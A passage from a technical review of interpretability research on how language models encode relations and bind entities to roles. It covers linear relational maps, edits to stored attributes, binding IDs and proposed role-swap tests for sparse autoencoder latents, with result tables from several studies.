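For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, β was 2.25. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out that this formula differs from the original, purely linear idea because it includes β and b.

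The team scored each map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token. Causality is the share of attempts in which an edit calculated from the map changes the model's answer to a chosen alternative. The team calculated both scores from only the first token of the object and used only facts that the model already got right.

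### Which relations fit

The data covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including word forms, common sense and stereotypes about occupations. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the relations. The range was wide:

| Relation | Different objects in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
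| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Relations with few possible objects are easier to fit. Setting β to zero, which makes the map return the same answer for every subject, still gave an average faithfulness of 17%, compared with 43% for β = 1 and 59% for β = 2.25. Some scores are based on very few cases, such as about ten occupations for the gender relation.

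GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies, so it can produce facts that the map does not recover. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves these facts in a more complicated, nonlinear way. They also tried other linear methods, including a regression fitted to eight examples and a translation, o ≈ s + b, which has no matrix. These did worse on average than the averaged Jacobian, and none exceeded 6% on the CEO relation.

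A map trained on many more examples might still succeed where these fail. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a separate map for each relation to predict the direction that the model's output matrix assigns to the answer's token, then tested the maps on new subjects. The score was the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. These results show that subject vectors contain much of the information in linear form. They don't establish that the model reads the information that way, because training could find a map that the model never uses.

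### Editing an attribute with the inverse map

An edit uses the map in reverse to find the change in the subject's vector that would produce a different object. Suppose the first entry of a musician's vector encodes the instrument and the second encodes the birthplace. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.1), with b = (1, 0) and β = 1.

| Musician | Vector s | Map's output | Model's output | Next word |
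|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (1, 2) | (3, 0.2) | (3, 0.2) | trumpet |
| Cat Stevens | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0.1) | (−1, 0.4) | guitar |

The map's output for Stevens is slightly wrong. To make the model output "guitar" for Davis, we need a change Δs such that WΔs equals the model's output for Stevens minus its output for Davis, (−4, 0.2). Inverting W divides these entries by 2 and 0.1, which gives Δs = (−2, 2) and changes Davis's vector to (−1, 4). The first entry now matches Stevens's, but the second is far from both men's because dividing by 0.1 magnifies the map's small error tenfold.

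Ignoring the directions that W barely uses fixes this. The change is then (−2, 0), and Davis's vector becomes (−1, 2). The map sends this vector to (−1, 0.2), so Davis's instrument is now the guitar and his birthplace is unchanged. Hernandez and colleagues used this kind of approximate inverse, keeping 198 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions for the instrument relation. After one such edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band".

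Average causality was 81%, compared with an average faithfulness of 59%. An edit probably succeeds more easily because it only has to push the vector far enough in roughly the right direction. The researchers also chose the layer and the number of dimensions for each relation to maximize causality, which favors that score. They read samples and judged that the edited model still wrote fluently, but fluency doesn't establish that Davis's other attributes survived the edit.

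### Compressing 47 maps into one small network

Paccanaro and Hinton had noted that a separate matrix for every relation takes many parameters, and suggested building all of them from a few shared matrices. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, did something close to this for GPT-J. Its 47 matrices have 4,096 rows and columns each, about 788 million entries in total. The team replaced them with

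W_r = P_o (r_1 M_1 + r_2 M_2 + … + r_n M_n) P_s

Here P_s compresses the subject's vector to a few numbers, P_o expands the result to full size, and the M's are small shared matrices. The weights r_1 to r_n are calculated from the model's vector for the relation's name. With 50 dimensions for subjects and objects and n = 6, the whole set has about 450,000 parameters.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the 47 separate maps from averaged Jacobians, which scored 41%. The comparison favors the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them to produce the correct object and counted a prediction as faithful only if it was correct, whereas the Jacobian maps imitate GPT-J, including its mistakes. On subjects left out of training, in a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving the relation's most common object.

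### A relation or a property of the objects?

If a few shared matrices are enough, the maps must have much in common. Christ and colleagues tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Among the original 47 relations, most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on another one. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, presumably because "tallest" starts with the same token as "tall".

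Their larger set deliberately included overlapping relations, and the maps fell into blocks within which one map could substitute for another. One block contained relations whose objects are countries, such as the country of a landmark or a food. Another contained antonyms of nouns and of adjectives. In a third, the subject's name often reveals the answer, as with theorems named after mathematicians. The team concluded that a map extracts a coarse property of the subject, such as its country, rather than representing a particular relation.

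Maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait scored around 65% on one another's subjects, but a map that ignored the subject could score at least 50% because there are only two possible answers. Transfer between country relations is more convincing because there are many countries to choose from. Maps for relations about age did not transfer to one another at all, although this was expected.

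Arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 9" gave a different result. Christ and colleagues trained a compressed network on three quarters of 50 such relations, and it produced maps for the rest that were 96% accurate. A map that extracted only a coarse property, such as "is a number", would fail here, because 13 plus 6 and 13 minus 3 have different answers. For everyday relations, the network worked on new relations only when they nearly duplicated ones in its training data. So maps can be specific to a relation, at least when the relations form a regular series and the researchers train the maps on the right answers.

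A city is in only one country, so for "city in country", extracting a property is nearly the same as applying a relation. The two differ when one subject has two objects of the same type. For example, Canada's capital is Ottawa and its largest city is Toronto, so a map that extracts "a major city of this country" could return either.

### The constant may carry the relation

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They split each map into its constant and its subject term, βWs, then combined the constant of one relation with the subject term of another. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and 24 athletes with both a sport and a playing position listed in the data. The table shows how many objects each combination got right in OLMo-3-7B, an open model.

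| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Subject term of the paired relation | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the constant for capitals with the subject term for largest cities produced as many capitals as the full map for capitals did. When the team repeated this with 500 constants estimated from other subjects, swapping the subject terms changed the counts by only one or two on average. So most of what distinguishes "capital" from "largest city" is in b, while W brings out information about the country that serves both relations.

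If two relations have the same W, their outputs differ by the same vector, b_1 − b_2, for every country. Before the model's final normalization, the score for "Ottawa" is then the sum of a contribution from Canada and a contribution from the relation, with no interaction between them. Deng and colleagues' country and capital groups could also be read this way. But the map got only 12 of the 22 capitals right, while the model got all of them, so addition doesn't explain the other 10.

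Rohweder and colleagues also found that they could predict a map's faithfulness without using the relation. They computed averaged Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with an entity's name in place of the braces, and checked how highly the result ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. In GPT-J and one Qwen model, decoding the subject's vector directly with the model's output matrix predicted faithfulness better.

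The researchers propose that a linear map works when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. They cite a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and others, which found that maps are more faithful when subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. Their own counts for OLMo's training data support this finding, with a correlation of 0.46. The maps' success may therefore depend partly on co-occurrence, although each map goes in one direction, from subject to object.

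Their analysis also found errors in how studies score these maps. For 54 of 91 people, the model's predicted university was just "University", the first token of many names, so a map can match it without identifying any university. The model also associates some names with the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the highest-ranked words included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel.

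### Stored facts and facts stated in the text

Nearly all these experiments concern associations that the model learned in training. Hernandez and colleagues came closest to testing a relation stated in the prompt with prompts that contradict what the model learned. One kind says twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then starts the same sentence a third time. Another states the falsehood once and tells the model to repeat it exactly. GPT-J almost always gave the false answer. They then applied the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject, here "England".

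| Prompt | True object ranked first by GPT-J | True object ranked first by the map | True object in the map's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement repeated | 2% | 54% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% | 78% |

Hernandez and colleagues present this as a way to detect when a model's output contradicts its own knowledge, and it is useful for that. But it fails to recover bindings. When the text assigned Oslo to England, the model followed the text, but the map usually still returned London. A researcher using the map to learn what the model had taken from the prompt would get the wrong answer.

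*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to whole sentences. In one example, the "subject" is "Yesterday, we watched a movie", the question is about its tense, and the answer is "past". The answer depends on the text, but tense is a property of the whole sentence, so the map would not have to determine which of two people did something to the other.

In "the dog chased the cat", a map from the chaser to the one chased cannot work. The vector at "dog" contains nothing about later words, so the map would give the same output for "the dog chased the hen". A map from the one chased to the chaser could work, because it would be applied at "cat", after the dog has been mentioned. In "the cat was chased by the dog", the chaser comes last, so only a map from the chaser to the one chased could work.

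A later mention of the dog, such as in a question at the end of the text, would avoid this problem. But the answer might then reach the final position through a head that attends directly to "cat", without ever being part of the vector at "dog". The Jacobian with respect to the dog's vector would mostly show how that vector affects where the head attends. This effect depends on a match between a query and a key, and averaging over many prompts would blur it because the position the head should attend to changes between prompts.

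Wattenberg and Viégas describe a version better suited to relations between words in the text. They treat a relation as present between two tokens when t_i ≈ At_j + b, where t_i and t_j are the tokens' vectors. Hernandez and colleagues instead predict the model's next word, which need not appear in the text. Using the token vectors, a researcher could fit A and b for "chased" on sentences with many different animals, then check whether the formula still picks out the right pair when the animals trade places.

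## Testing for binding by exchanging roles

Exchanging the roles of two animals in a sentence can test any of these methods, not only a relation map. A list of latents, an attribution graph, and a table of query and key features each describe what happens inside the model when it reads a sentence. A researcher can compare the descriptions for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", then edit the model based on them and see whether its answers change. A poorly chosen set of sentences lets a method pass without capturing roles.

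### Building the sentences

With 20 nouns and one verb, any noun can be the agent and any of the other 19 the patient, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. Writing each pair in the active and the passive voice gives 760 sentences, which form 190 families of four.

| Sentence | Agent | First noun |
|---|---|---|
| The baker pushed the painter | baker | baker |
| The painter was pushed by the baker | baker | painter |
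| The painter pushed the baker | painter | painter |
| The baker was pushed by the painter | painter | baker |

The agent is always the first noun in active sentences, so a test that uses only active sentences can't separate role from word order. With both active and passive sentences, the rule "the agent is the first noun" gets exactly two of the four sentences in each family right, which is the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Counting only families with all four sentences right distinguishes the rule from guessing, since guessing succeeds on one family in 16 on average and the rule succeeds on none.

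The verb should be reversible, meaning that either noun could plausibly act on the other. "Chased" is a poor choice with dogs and cats because dogs are more likely to chase cats than the reverse. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, give an example of this problem. They followed each of four sentences with "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The" and recorded a model's probabilities for the next word.

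| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | 0.994 | 0.0002 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | 0.995 | 0.0002 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The model favours the right answer every time, but its preference is much weaker when the lawyer does the treating. The average log-odds favour "doctor" by 3.4, or about 31 to 1, even though each person is the agent in two of the four sentences. This is probably because treating people is a doctor's job. Computing the same average for any candidate verb and pair of nouns shows how reversible they are for a particular model.

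Finally, the researcher excludes some sentences from any fitting and tests on those, choosing them based on what they want to rule out.

| Left out of the fitting | Sentences left out | What would then fail |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of the 190 noun pairs, in both orders | 152 | Stored combinations such as "baker pushes painter" |
| Four nouns whenever they are the agent | 152 | An unrelated direction for each noun in each role |
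| Four nouns in any role | 280 | Anything that works only for familiar nouns |

An SAE learns its latents from ordinary text, so the split applies to the researcher's later steps, such as picking out the latents that seem to mark agents.

McCoy and colleagues, who withheld "scientist" as a subject in one experiment, also checked that this kind of control works by applying their method to models whose internal structure they knew. The method generalised to unseen combinations of word and role when the model bound words to roles systematically, and failed when the model did not.

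### The reading test

For the reading test, the researcher chooses a rule that names the agent from the description of a sentence. The description passes if it differs between two sentences with exchanged roles and the rule names the right agent in all four sentences of each family with new nouns. The first condition alone is easy to meet, because a latent for "the first noun is baker" also differs between "the baker pushed the painter" and "the painter pushed the baker".

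The result also depends on what kind of rule is used to read the role from the description. Suppose the description contains two latents, "baker comes first" and "passive", each 0 or 1. The baker is the agent when exactly one of them is 1. A rule that multiplies the two latents can compute this, but a weighted sum with a threshold cannot. A rule that multiplies may therefore succeed by working out the role from word order and voice, even if the network never did. Limiting the rule to a weighted sum prevents this, so success then shows that the description already contained the role.

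A classifier restricted to sums might miss roles that a network stores in a form only a product can decode. Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried both additive and multiplicative classifiers. Reporting both results seems best, with the additive one counting as stronger evidence when it succeeds.

### The causal test

A description can pass the reading test by relying on information that the model never uses. For the causal test, the researcher runs the model on two sentences with exchanged roles and swaps only the components that supposedly carry the binding. The answer to "Who pushed someone?" should change from the baker to the painter, and the answer to "Who was pushed?" should change from the painter to the baker. Answers that don't depend on the roles, such as what kind of event took place, should stay the same.

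An edit that reverses a model's answers is much stronger evidence of binding than one that reduces them to chance. When a question has two possible answers, an intact model gives the original one nearly 100% of the time. Destroying the binding should lower this rate to about 50%, but so would many kinds of unrelated damage. Only a successful exchange should bring it close to 0%. Exchanging random components of the same size controls for the size of the edit.

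A component can pass this test without carrying a role. Late in the computation, it may already contain the answer "baker", and exchanging it for "painter" will reverse the answer. One remedy is to take the replacement from a sentence with other nouns. For example, the original sentence could be "The baker pushed the painter" and the replacement could come from "The author was pushed by the lawyer". Replacement components that carry only an assignment, such as the agent being the second noun, should make the model answer "painter", while those that carry the noun itself should make it answer "lawyer". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same logic when they gave one prompt an answer that didn't occur in the other.

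### Exchanging binding identifiers

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who studied short texts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model has to answer "Bangkok". Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model marks the members of each pair with a shared label, a binding ID, and answers by looking for the country with the same label as the person in the question. They suggested that the label is a vector added to the word's own vector:

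vector at the k-th country = f(country) + b_k

The vector at each name has the same form, with its own function and label. Nobody can observe b_k directly, but differences between labels are easy to estimate. Averaging the vectors at the first and second countries separately over many texts, then subtracting the first average from the second, cancels the countries' own contributions and leaves b_2 − b_1. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's exchanges the labels without changing the countries.

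The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters, still gave the answer that fitted the original text. The figures are corrected for the model's general preference for items that come later.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
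| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to the countries | 98% | 100% |

Exchanging the labels on one side reversed nearly every answer, and exchanging them on both sides restored the original pairing, a pattern that damage would not produce.

The labels also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own labels with labels estimated from a different task. Labels from sentences about which fruit each person likes gave 80% accuracy, and labels from descriptions of coloured shapes gave 71%. Labels from a task with long biographies gave only 47%. The task's own labels gave 88%, and random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. Exchanging labels had a more reliable effect in larger models.

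These results are strong evidence that the model binds names to countries, but the experiment exchanges partners, not roles. Alice can live in France, but France cannot live in Alice, so the model never has to work out which member of a pair lives in the other. Feng and Steinhardt also tried texts with three linked items, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts", and the exchanges again reversed nearly all the answers. But they kept one of the three items constant in each test, so the model still had to track only one kind of pairing.

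Since 2023, researchers have looked more closely at what the labels contain. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Dai and others found in 2024 that a few dimensions of the vectors encode the order of the entities and attributes, and that changing the vectors along these dimensions pairs an entity with a different attribute. Lee and colleagues later exchanged order and lexical coordinates inside the keys of single attention heads. To check for memorised items, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) estimates the labels at the query position from half of the entities, then tests whether exchanging them switches the answer for the other half.

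Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, come closer to exchanging roles. Their texts give each person several attributes. One says "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", then that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Either city could be a birthplace or a home, so Phoenix and Perm could be swapped. To answer a question correctly, the model must identify both the person a city belongs to and the relation that links them.

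Dai and colleagues numbered the people and the relations by order of introduction, then fitted a linear map from the vector at each city to its two numbers. Two to five dimensions were enough for an almost perfect fit in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the cities formed a grid, with people along one direction and relations along another. When they moved a city's vector across this grid, the city's score as an answer was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Moving a vector the same distance in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

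They also shifted the relation number in the question "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which gives an example without stating the relation. Shifting the number at "Perm" lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the city that stood in the other relation to Jose. This edits the relation itself, which the binding-ID experiments could not do. The reported effects are changes in the answers' scores, which are weaker evidence than a count of reversed answers.

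### Agents and patients

Denning and colleagues first compared the vectors of active, passive and role-reversed sentences. They recognised that two voices were not enough, because a classifier could correctly judge whether two sentences have the same meaning by checking whether the nouns have changed places and whether only one sentence contains "by". Their second experiment used 12 constructions, including "The man gave the milk to the woman" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each construction had a version with the man and woman exchanged, and 50 sets of words gave 1,200 sentences.

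The classifiers had to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient or had them swapped. Each was trained on ten of the twelve constructions and tested on the other two, covering all 66 possible splits. Classifiers that used the models' hidden vectors mostly scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. For the best layer, in GPT-2 Small, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the split, which suggests that the classifier had learned details of particular constructions. Classifiers that used attention weights did better. One that used a single head in BERT reached 79%, and in that head the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most constructions.

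That head is good evidence that a transformer can extract roles from varied sentences, but much of the test has not been done. The classifier had seen the same nouns in training, so the result covers new constructions but not new nouns. Denning and colleagues could run the attention analysis only on BERT, because a word in a GPT-style model cannot attend to later words. They also did not edit the head to see whether the model's answers change, so the rest of BERT may not use the roles the head detects.

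### Exchanging roles in a list of words

Dawlah and colleagues came closest to the full design for a sparse decomposition. They tested the J-lens, a recent method from Gurnee and others that assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Strengthening a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say that word later. Rebuilding a vector from its 16 strongest word directions gives a short list of words, much like a list of active SAE latents. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether such a list records who did what.

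The 2,400 test sentences crossed role with position for three pairs of nouns, such as doctor and nurse, in four constructions. The models were Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3. At the end of the sentence, a linear classifier identified whether a given noun was the agent with 98% to 99% accuracy from the full vector, but only 57% to 59% from the list. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions did slightly better than the list, at 59% to 64%. The decomposition drops the role even though the vector contains it, since accuracy was 95% to 98% from the part of the vector that the list leaves out.

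These classifiers had seen the noun pairs in training. On new pairs, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below 50% even for the full vector. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the set-up, and the task may be impossible, because a classifier given a vector that contains both "driver" and "passenger" cannot tell which one the question is about. At the noun itself, accuracy on new pairs was 59% to 64% for the full vector and 51% to 52% for the list. The limit there is 75% for active and passive sentences, because the model has not yet processed the verb when the noun comes first, which leaves half of these sentences to chance.

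Pushing a noun's vector along a fitted "agent" direction made Gemma 3 12B more likely to name that noun, and pushing it the other way made the model less likely to. But the model did not treat the noun differently according to its role. The pushes changed the gap between sentences where the noun was the agent and those where it was the patient no more than pushing along the direction for an absent noun did.

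Removing the ten strongest word directions at the noun lowered the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while its accuracy on questions about the people's professions stayed at 92%. Removing a random subspace had almost no such effect. So this model's list contains something that it needs for roles, although a classifier could not find the role there. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. None of these edits exchanged the two roles, so none could have shown a reversal.

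### Images and captions

Exchanging attributes is also a common test of models that connect images with text. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors and matches them by similarity. A model that bound colours to shapes would match a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere with "a red cube and a blue sphere" and reject "a blue cube and a red sphere". *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) cites earlier research by Yuksekgonul and others, which suggests that CLIP often pairs attributes with objects arbitrarily, as if each input were an unordered collection of concepts.

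As its title states, the 2025 paper finds that CLIP behaves like a bag of words when it compares an image with a text, but not within either one alone. The two levels of testing can give different results here too, since the vectors can contain a pairing that the model's matching step does not use. An SAE trained on CLIP's image vectors might then have latents that pass the reading test, yet exchanging them might leave CLIP's choice of caption unchanged.

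### Tests that researchers have yet to run

A brief search found no published role-swap test run directly on SAE latents, attribution graphs or query-key tables. The closest work on SAEs is by Zhang and McCoy, whose constructed latents stand for a word in a role. Their sentences were all in the active voice, so role and position coincided. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports "context-binding" latents, but uses "binding" in a different sense, to mean that a latent attaches to a main idea of the current text and so stands for different ideas in different texts. The researchers write that their findings do not directly prove a binding mechanism.

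Each method would need a different version of the test. With SAE latents, one could find latents at the full stop that follow the agent in both active and passive sentences, then exchange their activations between two sentences while leaving the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct unchanged. If the answer reverses only when that part is exchanged too, the latents do not capture the binding. With a query-key table, one could exchange the supposed role features in the input to a head's queries or keys alone, as Kamath and colleagues did with "red" and "yellow". With an attribution graph, the model would have to recompute its attention patterns after the edit, because frozen patterns would make each head keep reading from the same word.

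### Passing for the wrong reason

Order of mention is the factor most likely to be mistaken for role. Feng and Steinhardt showed that the labels they identified do not depend on a word's current position. When they swapped the positions that the model assigned to the two names, the answers barely changed. But the model may still have assigned the labels by order of mention, as the 2024 finding about ordering suggests. A label that means "first pair" would pass every test that exchanges partners. If a rule took "first" to mean "agent", it would correctly pick the baker in "The baker pushed the painter" but wrongly pick the painter in "The painter was pushed by the baker".

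Separate latents for each noun in each role are harder to detect. Latents for "baker as agent" and "painter as patient" would distinguish the two sentences of a family in which the baker pushes from the two in which the painter does. Exchanging them with "painter as agent" and "baker as patient" could reverse the model's answer. These latents record the binding for sentences about bakers and painters, but they include nothing common to all agents. Testing on nouns left out of the fitting would reveal this.

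Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection implies that a description that passes with new nouns might still work only for one event at a time. A researcher could check this by adding sentences like "The baker pushed the painter and the lawyer pushed the author" and "The baker pushed the author and the lawyer pushed the painter", which have the same list of role latents. Twenty nouns give 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 such sentences to sample from.

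### Failing although the model binds

A model may also spread a binding over several token positions, so that no single vector contains it. In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", for example, "Alice" and "France" might share one label and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. Neither the vector at "Bob" nor the one at "Thailand" then contains the fact that Bob lives in Thailand. Pooling the latents from all positions into one list gives Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and two labels. Swapping the countries gives the same list, so the pooled description fails the reading test. A separate list for each position passes, because the swap changes the label at "Thailand". Wattenberg and Viégas point out more generally that relational information may only be visible in pairs of token vectors.

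They also warn that such labels encode information by reference. A latent for "label 2" would be active on whichever items came second, and these might have nothing else in common. Someone naming latents from the texts that activate them most would probably call it uninterpretable and set it aside, missing the binding information it carries.

An exchange test can also fail because it looks for the wrong mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt found that Tülu 13B, a model tuned to follow instructions, used no binding IDs in one task. The model had to choose between options like "A: Positive" and "C: Negative", which came before the question. The researchers copied vectors from a version with the letters exchanged. Copying only the vectors at the end of each option, where the text was the same in both versions, was almost enough to switch the answer. So the vector at the end of an option held its letter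 directly, and an experiment that exchanged only labels would have missed this.

Most of these interventions rest on average differences between vectors. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* acknowledges that such estimates may understate the mechanism if the binding is nonlinear, spread over several subspaces or transformed from layer to layer. Edits can also be too weak. To check their tools, Dawlah and colleagues exchanged the word directions for two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model name the other person. The probability of the other noun rose by less than 0.005 in all three models, below the 0.05 they had required, so their failure to move the binding may reflect weak edits. As a better check, they propose copying in the whole vector from the sentence with the roles reversed. If even that does not change the answer,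 the researcher is editing the wrong layer or position, and exchanging a few latents there cannot show whether the model binds.
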